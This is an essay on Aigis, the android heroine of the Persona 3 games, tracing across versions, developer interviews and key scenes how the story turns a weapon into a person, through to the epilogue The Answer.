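# Aigis in Persona 3: an android weapon who becomes a person

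## Persona 3 and what its makers said about Aigis

Persona 3 is a role-playing game that the Japanese company Atlus released for the PlayStation 2 in July 2006. The player controls a teenage boy who transfers to a new high school in 2009 and lives through the school year one day at a time. Each day has a daytime and an evening, and most activities use up one or the other, so spending the afternoon with a friend rules out most other activities until evening. Many of the people he can spend time with have a Social Link, a series of optional scenes in which a friendship or romance deepens rank by rank. A strong link also strengthens the beings he summons to fight.

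The fighting takes place in the Dark Hour, a hidden hour at midnight. Most people pass through it unaware, in the form of upright coffins. Monsters called Shadows feed on the minds of anyone still conscious, and the high school turns into a tower full of Shadows. A handful of students stay awake and fight them as the Specialized Extracurricular Execution Squad, or SEES. Every member can summon a Persona, a being that embodies the summoner's psyche, by putting a gun-shaped device called an Evoker to their head and pulling the trigger. The Evoker fires no bullets. Yu Namba, who led the English-language project at Atlus, said in Digital Devil Database's *Persona 3 Atlus Interview* that the basic rule is one Persona per person, except for the protagonist, who can carry many and switch between them.

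Researchers at the Kirijo Group, the corporation that built the city, collected Shadows in the hope of harnessing their power. Ten years before the story opens, they lost control of the experiment and created the Dark Hour. The group also built androids called Anti-Shadow weapons to destroy Shadows, and Aigis is the last survivor. SEES meets her during a summer trip to the island of Yakushima, and she joins the team, fighting with built-in machine guns and rocket launchers.

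She also has a Persona. The game treats a Persona as a manifestation of its user's psyche, so Aigis has a psyche of some kind from the start.

Atlus has released several versions of Persona 3, and they differ in two ways that are important to any account of Aigis. Only some let the player befriend her through a Social Link, and only some include The Answer, the epilogue in which she becomes the lead character.

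| Version | Release | Aigis's Social Link | The Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 3 | 2006 | No | No |
| Persona 3 FES | 2007 | Yes | Yes |
| Persona 3 Portable | 2009 | Yes | No |
| Persona 3 Reload | February 2024 | Yes | No (a separate expansion) |
| Episode Aigis, expansion for Reload | September 2024 | No | Yes, remade |

In the first version, a player could fight beside Aigis for months but had no Social Link with her. She was not the only teammate without one. The boys on the team had none either, as the makers of Reload pointed out in 4Gamer's *Interview with Development Team on Remaking Persona 3* (2023, in a fan translation). FES added hers nine months after the original release. For a while, it was unclear whether Reload would include it. When 4Gamer's interviewer suggested that the remake would leave out the additions from FES and Portable, the director, Takuya Yamaguchi, replied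 only that the links were basically those of the original. Later that year, the Japanese games magazine Famitsu asked directly about Aigis's link, and the producer, Ryota Niitsuma, gave in and confirmed it.

The remade epilogue had a narrower escape. Kazuhisa Wada, another of the producers, told Digital Trends that the team nearly gave up on it.

### The designers

An interview is good evidence of what a designer was trying to do, but much weaker evidence of what the finished game contains. For example, Katsura Hashino, who directed and produced Persona 3, once wanted the credits to roll over the protagonist's funeral, with a turnout that depended on how the player had lived. He discussed the idea with the staff, but it never went in. He described it in a 2019 interview, which the fan site Source Gaming translated as *Katsura Hashino Interview with Den Fami Nico Gamer about Persona 3*, and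 said he was now glad to have dropped it.

Much of what the makers said reached English through fan translations, which is a second reason for doubt. Source Gaming warns that its version may not accurately reflect Hashino's opinions. The gist is probably reliable, but arguments that depend on a single English word are not.

Shigenori Soejima, the art director and character designer, has spoken most fully about Aigis's design. He wanted her to remind people of the robots in manga, but he hesitated because no such robot exists today and the game is set in a recognizable modern city. He later came to see her as vital to giving the game its own identity, and she became one of the most popular characters among the developers. In 2014 he named her as his personal favorite.

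Soejima also chose Aigis for the logo of Atlus's 2018 dancing game based on Persona 3. In a fan translation of Persona Official Magazine (2018), he explains that he ruled out the protagonists because their logos would have looked too similar. He then hesitated between Aigis and Koromaru, the team's dog, and settled on Aigis because Koromaru was not really representative of the game. The choice supports his claim about identity, but the support is limited because he was filling a mascot's role, which Teddie had filled in the previous dancing game, and the other candidate was a dog.

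Soejima's doubts about Aigis were an artist's doubts about plausibility and tone, and he dropped them because the design worked. They don't show whether he thought of her as a person. In the same interview he remarks that characters also belong to the fans once they are released, which is a fair limit on his own authority.

Hashino said a great deal about what the game means but nothing about Aigis. He and Soejima spoke to Weekly Famitsu (2006) in September of that year, about two months after the game's release. According to the fan translation, Hashino said that the Evoker gesture has nothing to do with suicide and expresses a resolve to accept that death can come at any time. He also said that he did not want the Shadows to be invaders from another world, so they come out of human beings and work by getting inside them. Their victims, who drift about without will, stand for people who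 have not decided how to live and are in some sense already dead.

The young heroes are in what Hashino called a "moratorium", the period of youth when people can still put decisions off. At first they treat their powers as a private playground, but battle then makes the decision impossible to ignore. Hashino compared Japan with countries where the army conscripts people of that age, who may have to risk their lives to protect something. He said he had designed the game to let young players feel that time is irreplaceable and that they will face a decision at the end of it.

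The 2019 interview explains where this came from. Hashino had written the original proposal largely alone, at a time when Japanese commentators were contrasting comfortable youth at home with young people dying in wars abroad. The proposal describes the game as an effort to support young people who have not found "something to live for (= something to die for)". He wanted players to experience something they could not rehearse in real life, and to ask whether they could die if they had a reason to. This is why, as he summarized it, players must choose near the end of the story between fighting the final enemy, which will surely kill them, and refusing, which ends the world. He thought a player who merely follows somebody else's story might as well be reading manga.

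In the 2006 conversation, the two men discuss a shower scene, a fish market that never got past planning and a cut-down dungeon where the team chases tanks, but they never mention Aigis. She does not come up in the opening part of the 2019 interview either, so any link between Hashino's theme and her character is an inference.

Aigis's story can still be read as the game's theme approached from the opposite direction. The young people Hashino describes have nothing to die for, but the Kirijo Group built Aigis with something to die for, before she could ask what that should be. If a person who has not decided how to live is in some sense dead, then a weapon that has never had to decide has in some sense not started living. Hashino offered no support for this reading in either interview, so any support has to come from the game's scenes.

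Wada told 4Gamer that more than half of the team behind the remake, Persona 3 Reload, were not yet developers when the original came out and first knew it as players. The developers also said they had kept the original's world, story and characters, so they meant their Aigis to be the same character rather than a new interpretation.

In the 2023 interview, which Famitsu published in its own English version, the magazine asked who Aigis is as a character and what makes her unique. Yamaguchi talked about combat. He said the protagonist and his friends remain ordinary students however spectacular their moves look, whereas Aigis is "the one and only superhuman entity in this game", which let the team animate her more dynamically. Niitsuma discussed her 3D model. The PlayStation 2 version had heavily stylized proportions, but figurines and other spin-off products had since accustomed fans to a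 more realistic Aigis. The team also wanted to keep stressing that nothing else in the world of Persona 3 is like her. They started with the model from the 2018 dancing game, then worked as if from scratch, making many adjustments that Yamaguchi and the modelers coordinated in detail.

The new proportions mean little on their own, since Yamaguchi told 4Gamer that the whole cast had changed in the same direction. The stated aim of setting her apart is specific to Aigis. Asked about her character, two of the remake's leads described a body and a fighting style, and both placed her outside the human group. Their silence about her inner life is weak evidence that they thought it unimportant, because they were promoting the game some months before its release and guarding its plot. Promotion for the epilogue shifted the emphasis. PlayStation Blog's *Persona 3 Reload Episode Aigis* introduced its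 heroine as an android who has learned human feeling and knows the grief of loss. The two descriptions are compatible, since a character can keep an inhuman body while her feelings become familiar, and a remake that exaggerated her inhuman body would make those feelings more striking.

### The actors

Performers are closer to the finished work than a proposal writer is, because the player hears the performers' choices. However, their accounts of Aigis are mostly secondhand.

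Maaya Sakamoto has voiced Aigis in Japanese since 2006. In *Aigis Voice Actor Maaya Sakamoto Shared Thoughts on Persona 3 Reload*, Liu summarizes an interview in which Sakamoto said she had worried that, after so many years, she would not be able to portray Aigis accurately again, but that the character came back easily once recording began. She also remembered that the actors had recorded the original game separately, so she had to imagine everyone else's performance while giving her own.

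The English-language actors came closer to saying what they thought the character was about. Karen Strassman, who played Aigis in the original, and Dawn M. Bennett, who plays her in Reload, both appeared in a behind-the-scenes video from Atlus. According to The Outerhaven's summary of the video, Aigis is an android built to fight Shadows, but she wants to be more human, form a connection, feel what people feel, and have a purpose beyond the one programmed into her. Strassman added that the role had meant a great deal to her and that she had wanted to touch people's souls.

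The Outerhaven does not quote these lines or say which of the two women said what, and the video was publicity. Still, this is the only statement here that makes the wish for a purpose of her own central to Aigis's character. It shows what two actors believed they were playing, but it cannot show that the script gives Aigis this wish from the start. That matters because a machine that longs to be human from its first scene has a different story from one that develops the longing later.

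### The names

The game itself contains evidence that doesn't depend on translators or publicity. Soejima told Weekly Famitsu that the Personas this time drew on Greek mythology and that he had tried to make the overall theme as easy to understand as possible. The references for Aigis all point to the goddess Athena.

"Aigis" is the Greek form of "aegis", the shield of Athena. The name plainly fits a weapon whose strongest impulse is to guard the protagonist. Steelrising, an unrelated action game about an automaton in revolutionary France, also has a heroine named Aegis. PlayStation Blog's *Meet Aegis, Steelrising's automaton dancer* explains her name as the shield Athena wields to protect Zeus.

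Aigis's first Persona is Palladion. In Greek legend, the Palladion was a statue of Athena that kept Troy safe while it stayed inside the walls, and the city fell after the Greeks stole it. The Persona later changes into Athena herself.

Other characters' Personas also change form. Junpei, the protagonist's friend and the team's clown, goes from Hermes to Trismegistus, and Ken, the youngest member, goes from Nemesis to Kala-Nemi, so a new Persona does not by itself show that a machine has become a person. But the names of Aigis's two Personas suit that change, because a statue gives way to the living figure it represents. It is hard to believe that a team working from Greek myth chose this pair by accident, although none of the makers explains it in these interviews. Aigis herself is still named after a piece of equipment, even after the goddess who carries it becomes her Persona.

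## How the main story turns a weapon into a person

Aigis joins the story in July 2009, and the main game ends in March 2010. Five things about her during those months count toward personhood. The weakest evidence is her ability to summon a Persona, which she has from the start. She also acts against a command, cares for someone, and comes to understand death, and the people around her treat her as a friend.

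### A weapon on the beach

On the trip to Yakushima, Junpei talks the other boys into trying to pick up girls. The last girl they approach is Aigis, an android who has escaped from the Kirijo Group's laboratory on the island. Mitsuru, the student leader of SEES and heir to the company, needs to recover her. Aigis embraces the protagonist and tells the group that staying with him is her highest priority, but she can't say why.

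Shuji Ikutsuki, the adult who supervises SEES, puts her on the team, and she moves into the dormitory. At night she lets herself into the protagonist's room to watch over him. She later enrolls at his school. She talks as if filing reports, and in Japanese she ends her sentences with "de arimasu", a stiff phrase that Japanese audiences associate with soldiers. She also translates for the dog Koromaru.

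In *Aegis: The First Mission*, a 2007 mobile-phone prequel set ten years earlier, the researchers working on Aigis disagree over whether she should talk and act like a robot, according to Megami Tensei Wiki. Meanwhile, she carries a child back to the laboratory because she is worried about the child's safety. This suggests that her mechanical speech was never good evidence of an empty mind, although a different company, Bbmf, developed the prequel.

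Even without the prequel, a leftover instruction would be a simple mechanical explanation for her behavior in July. She has a strong urge that concerns one person and overrides ordinary manners, and she can't explain it. The later plot makes this suspicion more serious by revealing that she once had a mission involving this boy.

### What her Persona proves

Aigis has a mind in the story because the writers decided that Personas come from the psyche and then gave one to a robot. Treating her Persona as proof that she has a mind is therefore circular, and it doesn't help us work out whether a real machine could have a mind.

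According to Moegirlpedia, a Chinese-language fan encyclopedia, an Anti-Shadow weapon gets both its mind and its Persona from a material called the Plume of Dusk. The plume is a thin, feather-like crystal with intricate circuitry inside, and it reacts to interference almost as living tissue does. Each android's personality module holds two matching plumes shaped like a butterfly's wings, so the pair is called the Papillon Heart.

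A plume makes it possible for a machine to develop a personality, though it doesn't contain one at first. Under the right conditions a personality can arise, and the plume records everything about it. A personality that has developed far enough can survive even if the machine's thinking circuits burn out. It can't exist apart from the plume, but the plume is unharmed if the personality disappears.

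According to the *Persona 3 Club Book*, a companion volume that the encyclopedia cites, Nyx, the being whose arrival would end the world, collided with the Earth hundreds of millions of years ago, and the plumes are fragments of her outer shell. They are partly matter and partly information, and they keep special machines running during the Dark Hour. Evokers and Mitsuru's motorcycle both contain them.

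This is weaker evidence than a scene in the game, since it comes through a fan site and partly from a guidebook. If it is right, Aigis thinks with a piece of the enemy, but the material alone does not make a person, because nobody in SEES thinks of the motorcycle, which contains the same material, as a teammate.

Like Aigis, Koromaru is a Persona-user who isn't human. He is a Shiba Inu who kept guarding a shrine after Shadows killed his owner, a priest, and he summons his Persona with a special collar instead of an Evoker. His Persona shows that he has an inner life, but he remains a dog. The members of Strega, a rival group of Persona-users, got their powers from Kirijo experiments, so having artificial powers does not rule out being a person either.

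The charge of circularity is fair. The game assumes that Aigis has a mind and never argues for it, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that machines could have minds. But in July it is still unclear whether she will have a life of her own, and the plot can settle that through what she does.

### Refusing an order and losing control

Ikutsuki has told SEES that destroying twelve powerful Shadows will end the Dark Hour for good. They destroy the last one on 3 November, but the next night the Dark Hour comes as usual. Ikutsuki admits that he lied and that their victories have helped bring on the end of the world. He has also reprogrammed Aigis, who helps him take her teammates prisoner. He kills Mitsuru's father and orders Aigis to execute the captives, but she breaks out of his control and frees them.

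This is her clearest act of disobedience. She may be refusing to kill her friends, or an older instruction to protect the protagonist may be overriding a newer one. The second reading is hard to rule out in November, when she still can't explain her attachment to him. It fits less well with her freeing everyone, since the priority she announced on Yakushima concerned only him, though a bodyguard might reasonably want the protagonist's allies alive too.

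The episode also shows how vulnerable she is, because somebody with the right access can turn her against the people she lives with. This sets her apart from the others, though less than it would in our world, because Shadows can also strip humans of their will.

Aigis also escapes control in combat. In Orgia Mode, she fights with much greater force and chooses her own actions for a few turns, then overheats and can do nothing until she recovers. In the original and FES, as TV Tropes points out, the player can't directly control any of the companions. They choose their own moves under general instructions, so Aigis in Orgia Mode is only somewhat freer than Junpei on an ordinary turn. Portable and Reload let the player choose each companion's moves, so a teammate who stops taking orders is much more unusual there.

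In Orgia Mode, Aigis becomes more destructive and less discriminating, then shuts down. This makes her more like a weapon with its safety off than a person showing early signs of free will. When she disobeys Ikutsuki, by contrast, she holds her fire. Aigis no longer has Orgia Mode in the remade epilogue, but PlayStation Blog found that the new android Metis gets the combat boost and is then stunned.

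### Moonlight Bridge

In November, a friendly transfer student named Ryoji Mochizuki joins the school. Aigis is immediately hostile to him and warns the protagonist that Ryoji is dangerous, again without knowing why. On the night of 2 December, under a full moon, she confronts Ryoji on Moonlight Bridge, having finally remembered the reason.

Ten years earlier, she fought a being called Death on the same bridge. Her mission was to defeat it and so prevent the arrival of Nyx. When she realized she could not win, she sealed Death inside the protagonist, then a small boy and the only survivor of a nearby car crash. Death has since left him and taken human form as Ryoji, who did not know what he was until Aigis told him. She attacks him, and he wrecks her with little effort.

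The objection about her mission is now at its strongest, because a military operation caused her devotion. That devotion may be left over from the operation rather than her own.

Knowing what caused a feeling does not settle whose feeling it is. Parents' love for their children has biological causes, and few people would say it therefore belongs to someone else. The comparison is imperfect because no company designed those parents for a purpose. But Aigis's orders do not fully explain what she did on the bridge. Her mission was to defeat Death, and she improvised by sealing it inside a child.

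Sealing Death inside the boy was also a terrible thing to do to him. Once Aigis remembers doing it, she has a reason to care what happens to him that has nothing to do with guarding Death. By December, Death has already left him and enrolled at the school. If her attachment were only a means of keeping Death locked up, it should have ended when Death left.

Persistence alone doesn't answer the objection, because a faulty program might also keep running after its purpose was gone. A better test is whether Aigis's devotion changes once she understands where it came from.

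### Repair and resolve

Ryoji nearly destroys Aigis, but the Kirijo Group's engineers rebuild her, and she returns with emotions that the others recognize more easily. Her repair sets her apart from Mitsuru's father, whom the engineers could not have rebuilt. Aigis has known Death as a target for ten years, but the idea that death takes people away for good is new to her.

When Aigis's Persona changes into Athena, her friends encourage her to believe that she can change. A fan-written TV Tropes page singles out this scene as especially poignant, and also mentions that Ryoji apologizes to her. In apologizing, he treats her as a person, although he has more reason than any other character to see her as the weapon that came to destroy him.

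Other people's treatment of Aigis can't prove that she has a self, since people also name their cars and thank their vacuum cleaners. But SEES also expects her to make up her own mind, which demands more of her than affection does. Ryoji has told the team that nobody can defeat Nyx. If they kill him, they will forget everything and live in peace until the end, and if they spare him, they will have to live knowing that the end is coming. On the path that leads to the full ending, Aigis decides to stand against Nyx with her friends.

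Aigis fought in 1999 because that was her mission. In January 2010, after losing to Death twice, she knows better than anyone what she is up against, and she chooses to fight anyway. Her choice is some support within the game for reading her story as Hashino's theme in reverse.

### The player's part

None of this depends on her Social Link. FES added the link along with a new Arcana, according to PlayStation Blog's *A FES-tivus for the rest of us* (2012). An Arcana is the tarot category to which a link belongs, and hers is Aeon.

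The link starts very late. RPG Site's *Persona 3 Reload*, a guide to the remake's version, gives 8 January as the first possible date, a little over three weeks before the final battle. Dragonatrix's *Persona 3 FES*, a written playthrough of the main story, reaches that date in chapter 106 of 121. By then Aigis has already defied Ikutsuki, remembered the bridge and come back from repair, so the link lets the player deepen a new life that has already begun.

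In Reload, the link has ten ranks, and certain answers earn extra points toward the next one. Early on, Aigis talks about how distressing separation from a loved one can be. At the fourth rank, she concludes that living "is something that can't be done alone", and the best answer is "You might be right." At the fifth, a stranger mistakes the protagonist for Aigis's boyfriend, and Aigis wonders whether she has done something wrong.

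At the seventh rank she asks why he is so important to her. The player can answer that it is love or that they are friends, and neither answer earns any points. At the eighth rank she brings up 31 January, the date of the final battle, and tells him she loves him so much that she feels she might break down. The player can return her love or turn her down, and the link can reach its tenth and last rank either way.

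In the older versions, FES and Portable, the completed link ends with Aigis confessing her love, whichever protagonist the player has chosen. With Portable's female protagonist, Aigis laments not being a boy.

Judging by the scoring in Reload, the player shapes Aigis less than the format suggests and mostly endorses thoughts she already has. Seven answers earn points, and three of them simply agree with something she has said. The only one that contradicts her, "That's not true", earns one point, while the others earn three each.

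Her question at the seventh rank is different, because she has a feeling and asks somebody else to name it. People do this too, especially teenagers, though it could also look like a machine asking its user for a setting. Everyone learns words like "love" from other people, and needing help with the word doesn't mean the feeling came from outside. The guide leaves open whether answering "friends" changes the choices at the next rank, so it isn't clear how much depends on the player's answer.

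Her place in the dating system invites a harsher criticism. Aigis looks like a pretty girl, is devoted to the protagonist before he has done anything to earn it, comes into his bedroom at night, and eventually falls in love with him. Other women in the game make demands. Mitsuru's link requires the player to max out the protagonist's academic ability and come first in the class in an exam. RPG Site notes that Aigis's link has no such requirement, and the player only has to talk to her. The site's companion guide, RPG Site's *Persona 3 Portable*, jokingly promises to show readers "how to press her buttons", which fairly sums up what a critic would dislike.

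Some of this applies to the whole system. Yukari, a human teammate, also falls in love with the protagonist if the player makes the right choices, so Aigis is at least subject to the same rules as the human girls. The Portable guide calls the link's benefits for creating new Personas "muted" and recommends it mainly as a way to get to know Aigis better. Reload lets the player keep her as a friend, so the remake no longer treats romance as the natural end of her development.

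None of that solves the problem. In Reload, the player can refuse Aigis, but the guide describes no point at which she can do the same. Her story is supposed to be about a weapon that acquires a will of its own, yet in the one part of the game that deals with love, her will never goes against what the player wants. This criticism of the Social Link is fair, but it applies much less to the main plot, which worked without the link in 2006. In the main plot she disobeys, argues and makes decisions that don't depend on anyone courting her.

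### Graduation day

On 31 January the protagonist seals Nyx away at the cost of his life, but he lives for about another month. His friends forget the Dark Hour and everything they did in it, and only Aigis remembers. She lets him spend those weeks as an ordinary student.

This is the best evidence that her devotion has become her own. In July, she protected him by staying as close as possible, whether he liked it or not. Now she knows what he has done, and she looks after him by leaving him alone. The enemy is gone, and no one is giving her orders. A leftover command might well explain why she would stay at his side, but it is much harder to see how it would explain her tact.

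On 5 March, graduation day, the protagonist lies on the school roof with his head in Aigis's lap. She tells him that fighting Nyx made her think about what it means to be alive. She says people don't have to save the world to find meaning in life, because having someone to take care of can be enough. She has decided to keep protecting him, and she doesn't mind that others could do it too.

Aigis wants to protect the protagonist even though others could, because doing it would make her own life worth living. She has stopped thinking of herself as a weapon, which exists to do a job and can be replaced by anything that does it as well.

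The protagonist closes his eyes on the roof while Aigis is still talking. The original ending stops there, and The Answer confirmed his death a year later. Her promise is close to the priority she announced on the beach, and a determined sceptic could call it the same instruction, better worded. But she can now say why she has to be with him, which she could not do on the beach.

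## The Answer: Aigis after the protagonist's death

The Answer starts from a weakness that Aigis's graduation day promise leaves in the main story's case that she has become a person. If everything she values depends on one boy, his death should leave her with as little purpose as a weapon has after a war.

*The Answer* opens on 31 March 2010, the last day before the dormitory closes. The friends have handed in their Evokers, and Kotaku's review of the remake, *Episode Aigis*, describes them as hardly able to look at one another. Aigis plans to go back to the laboratory. According to *Persona 3 Reload Episode Aigis -The Answer- Review* (Joshua, 2024), she had nightmares after the protagonist's death, and now that the nightmares have stopped, she can't sleep at all.

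At midnight, 31 March starts over. The friends can't leave the dormitory, and an endless desert called the Abyss of Time has opened underneath it. Metis, an android of the same model as Aigis with a dark body and a red butterfly-shaped mask, attacks them. She calls Aigis her sister and intends to protect her by killing everyone else. According to the plot summary in Megami Tensei Wiki's *Episode Aigis*, Metis is about to kill Ken when Aigis sees a vision of the protagonist and summons Orpheus, his original Persona. Aigis has inherited the Wild Card, his ability to use many Personas.

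Once they have overpowered Metis, she explains that every day will be 31 March from now on, and that she had hoped to get rid of the Abyss by killing them. Her plan has some logic to it. According to *The Answer*, Feinne's written playthrough of the FES version, the Abyss opened because the friends wanted to linger in the past, and it owes most of its size to them. Without the mourners, it would presumably stop growing.

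Metis joins the group, and they descend into the dungeon together. At the end of each stretch they watch a scene from somebody's past, usually a painful one. Feinne says these scenes show why each of them first summoned a Persona, and Kotaku points out that most of them had lost someone, or had nobody, before they met. Aigis was the exception, because her makers built her to have a Persona. Her second power comes after a death, much as the others' first powers did, which makes it better evidence of an inner life than Palladion was. Nyx's herald had already hinted in the main story, though, that she might have this potential.

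### Whether to bring him back

At the bottom of the Abyss, the friends defeat a Shadow in the shape of the protagonist, which Feinne describes as their regret in visible form. Keys then appear in their hands, and the friends can use these either to walk out into 1 April or to return to the time before the final battle and try to save the protagonist.

Yukari, who loved him, wants to go back, but most of the others want to go home. They can't agree, so they fight one another for the keys in pairs: Akihiko, a senior on the team, with Ken, Junpei with the dog Koromaru, and Mitsuru with Yukari. Aigis fights alongside Metis and wins, although she has not made up her mind. The Persona she has inherited, Orpheus, seems apt because in Greek myth Orpheus goes down to the underworld to fetch his dead wife and loses her by looking back.

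Aigis then rejects both options. According to Jesse Lab's *Episode Aigis Ending, Explained* in The Escapist, she takes the group to the moment of the protagonist's sacrifice because she wants to understand why he made it. Nobody had proposed this, and it is her most independent act in the epilogue.

Automaton's *How Persona 3 Reload's upcoming Episode Aigis draws parallels* compares players who stop before the epilogue to characters who accept Ryoji's offer to forget. The comparison fits Aigis even better, because in her grief she has wished to be a machine without feelings, which would spare her much as forgetting would. Undoing the protagonist's death would spare her too. She turned down Ryoji's offer in the winter, and she turns down the chance to undo the death by going to see it.

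The friends see that the protagonist spent his life force on a seal meant less to hold Nyx back than to keep human beings from reaching her. Metis says that Nyx is neither hostile nor malevolent. The danger comes from people's longing for death, which calls to Nyx and has taken the form of a monster called Erebus. When Erebus can't break the seal, it attacks Aigis, because she has the same power as the boy who made it. The friends beat Erebus, but it will probably return for as long as people wish for death. If they had gone back and saved the protagonist, they would have removed the only thing keeping Erebus from Nyx.

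Aigis had blamed herself for failing to keep her promise to protect him. She now knows that no bodyguard could have saved him, because he gave up his life on purpose. Metis helps her see that she can still keep the promise by protecting what he died for. Aigis worked out this task herself after refusing the two she was offered, though a sceptic could still see it as a new assignment for a weapon that had none.

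### What Aigis cast off

The friends open the front door of the dormitory and find themselves in the Velvet Room, where an old man called Igor helps people with the Wild Card fuse their Personas. Metis is there too. When Mitsuru asks who Metis really is, Aigis answers that she herself could not bear the pain of losing the protagonist and "wished to be a mere machine again", so Metis must be "the part of myself I wished away." Aigis accepts Metis, and the two become one.

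Most accounts take this to mean that Metis is Aigis's humanity. Lab calls her the human half and Game8's *Episode Aigis Ending Explained* the human side, while Siliconera calls her the more emotional side. The fan-database entry *Metis* instead describes her as Aigis's wish to stay a machine rather than become human and mourn.

The dialogue rules out the database's reading that Metis is Aigis's wish to be a machine. Aigis made that wish and it drove Metis out of her, so Metis can't be the wish itself. The reading also conflicts with the entry's own statement that Metis includes Aigis's strong feelings for the protagonist, since someone who wanted to be a machine would try to lose those feelings.

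Metis's memories suggest the same thing. She tells Aigis that she woke up alone in the Abyss about a month earlier, with no past. She knew only that she had a sister who understood her, and that this sister would soon die unless Metis did something. A month before 31 March is the beginning of March, around the time of the protagonist's death.

Metis brings back Aigis's attachment without the months of company that taught Aigis what to do with it. Megami Tensei Wiki describes Metis as blunt, socially unaware and given to childlike meltdowns, because she has not lived among people as Aigis has. She cares about one person and would kill the rest. This makes it easy to mistake her for the return of the machine Aigis was on the beach in July, or a more dangerous version of it. But Aigis calls Metis her lonely sister, always afraid of being left alone, and it is hard to see why Metis would fear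 that if she embodied a wish to be a machine.

The wiki also classes Metis as both an Anti-Shadow weapon and a Shadow. Hashino wanted Shadows to come out of human beings. If the wiki's label is right, Metis is a Shadow that came out of Aigis, an android who fights Shadows.

### Psyche and Orgia Mode

Metis's Persona is Psyche, Greek for both "soul" and "butterfly", which explains the mask. The part of herself that Aigis threw away therefore has a Persona named after what Personas embody, which would be a strange name if Metis represented a wish to have no inner life.

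The myth of Psyche also fits fairly well. Psyche is a mortal woman who loses her husband, the god Eros, goes through a series of ordeals to recover him, and becomes immortal. Aigis also loses someone and comes out of her ordeals changed, but unlike Psyche, she doesn't get back the person she lost. Metis is named after the mother of Athena, and Aigis's Persona is named after Athena herself. In Hesiod's version, Zeus swallows Metis while she is pregnant and she goes on advising him from inside, which is close to what happens in the Velvet Room.

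Orgia Mode is harder to explain if Metis is Aigis's human half. According to the wiki, Aigis lost it when she awakened to a human consciousness. Metis has a stronger form called Neo Orgia Mode, which lasts longer and lets her use skills without using HP or SP. It seems odd that the human half would have a machine's special function.

It makes more sense if Orgia Mode stands for a loss of control. Losing control is a fault in a machine, but people often do it too in the first weeks after a death. Aigis may have been unable to bear this part of herself.

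The designers may have given Orgia Mode to Metis for a practical reason. The player now controls Aigis, and a lead character who kept ignoring the player and then overheating would be frustrating to play. Orgia Mode is therefore not good evidence of what Metis represents, though Psyche is.

### Whether a self needs grief

Aigis wanted to lose only the part of herself that hurt, but that turned out to be the same part that loved the protagonist. In the Velvet Room she takes back both the pain and the love, and says Metis came to help her "acknowledge and confront the pain of living."

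Aigis's grief is good evidence of a self because it is about one particular person. When a guard system loses what it guards, its owner can assign it to something else that serves just as well. Aigis still lives among friends she could guard, but they don't make up for losing the protagonist.

The claim goes too far if it means that she was incomplete as a person until she accepted the pain. Many people go numb after a death, and they are still people. Aigis doesn't even go numb. Before the reunion she can't sleep, she feels guilty about her promise, and she defends her friends from Metis. Lab finds it unclear how she could have separated off her emotional self at all, and the story is certainly inconsistent here, because the Aigis who remains still has many emotions after supposedly casting them out. A mere machine would also have no reason to wish to be a machine. Her grief shows that she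 already has a self, whether or not she can face that grief.

### The human half

One objection to the idea of a human half is that it equates being a person with being human, so an android becomes a person by getting as far as she can from what she is. Game8 says that Aigis wishes to become human once more and wakes up fully alive, like a human being. Aigis herself speaks of a "mere" machine. The epilogue offers only one attraction in being a machine, that machines feel nothing, and treats it as a temptation for Aigis to overcome.

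At the end of The Answer, the friends wake up on 1 April, but Aigis does not. She had told them in the Velvet Room that she was tired, as the protagonist was before he died. Fuuka, who supports the team by scanning enemies, runs a diagnostic and finds that Aigis's systems have burnt out. Lab attributes this to the strain of the protagonist's power, and Game8 attributes it to the merger with Metis. Aigis wakes up anyway. Feinne says that Aigis has achieved "true life".

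Unlike Pinocchio, who becomes a real boy as his reward, Aigis is still an android when she gets up. She decides to stay at school instead of returning to the laboratory. Yukari, who has resented her for most of the epilogue, apologizes and asks Aigis to be her roommate.

Humanity isn't always good in the epilogue either. Erebus consists of human malice and despair, and the supposedly human half of Aigis tries to kill an elementary school pupil when she first appears. Koromaru, a dog, mourned his owner long before Aigis mourned anyone, yet nobody suggests that he has a human half. The writers seem to use "human" loosely, to mean able to love somebody and be hurt by it.

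But her waking up creates a new difficulty. If Aigis can live with burnt-out systems, her machinery hardly seems to matter. Her recovery is less of a miracle if, as Moegirlpedia reports, her personality can survive in the Plume of Dusk, but her circuits are still only a container. So the reply answers the charge that Aigis has to have a human body, but not the complaint that being a machine has no worth in the story. Her friends accept her mechanical body, but nothing in the ending suggests that she is glad of it.

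### Watching over Aigis

The player controls Aigis in battle but has very little say in what she decides. One of the developers explained why in the magazine Dengeki Games, in a statement that Megami Tensei Wiki prints in Japanese and English. The wiki's translation blurs an important detail, but in the Japanese, the developer wants players who had controlled the main game's protagonist to look at the characters from above as well as through Aigis's eyes. The developer says these players can intervene in the playable parts but can only watch over Aigis and the others as the story unfolds, which is why there are hardly any choices.

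The player used to play as the protagonist and is now in roughly the dead boy's position, close to his friends but unable to decide anything for them. In February, Aigis looked after him by leaving him alone to enjoy his last weeks. In the epilogue, the player has to do something similar for her.

This partly answers the complaint that Aigis's will never goes against the player's in her Social Link. In The Answer, the player can't court or overrule her. Even the quarrel over the keys has only one outcome, as Game8 notes. This is only modest evidence of her independence, since any cutscene takes decisions away from the player, and Aigis is no freer from her writers than before.

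The epilogue has no Social Links. The protagonist's power grew through his friendships, but Aigis inherits that power and has to build her collection of Personas by fighting. Because the date is stuck at 31 March, she has no afternoons to spend with anyone. This suits a story about people who have stopped moving forward, but it leaves few scenes to show why the surviving friends matter to her. Joshua complains that most of the story comes at the beginning and the end, with only occasional flashbacks in between.

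PC Gamer's *17 years on, Persona 3 Reload: Episode Aigis is a faithful remake*, based on an hour of play, called the 2024 remake "exactingly faithful". The plot is the same, but Reload adds dormitory scenes in which Aigis spends time with her teammates. Kotaku mentions them reading books and watching films together. Each bonding scene also unlocks new combat techniques. The scenes are small, but they help her story because they show her enjoying the company of the people she will choose to stay with.

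Joshua found that Reload treats Aigis as a silent protagonist in every bonding scene and in some of the scenes with choices, and thought it jarring after hearing her talk through most of the main story. The silence also works against the idea in Dengeki Games that the player is just watching over her, because the player has to supply her side of each friendship.

Persona 4 Arena, a 2012 fighting game set more than two years after the epilogue, brings Aigis back with Athena as her Persona. She joins Mitsuru and Akihiko in the search for Labrys, an older Anti-Shadow weapon stolen from Mitsuru.

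## How critics and players received Aigis

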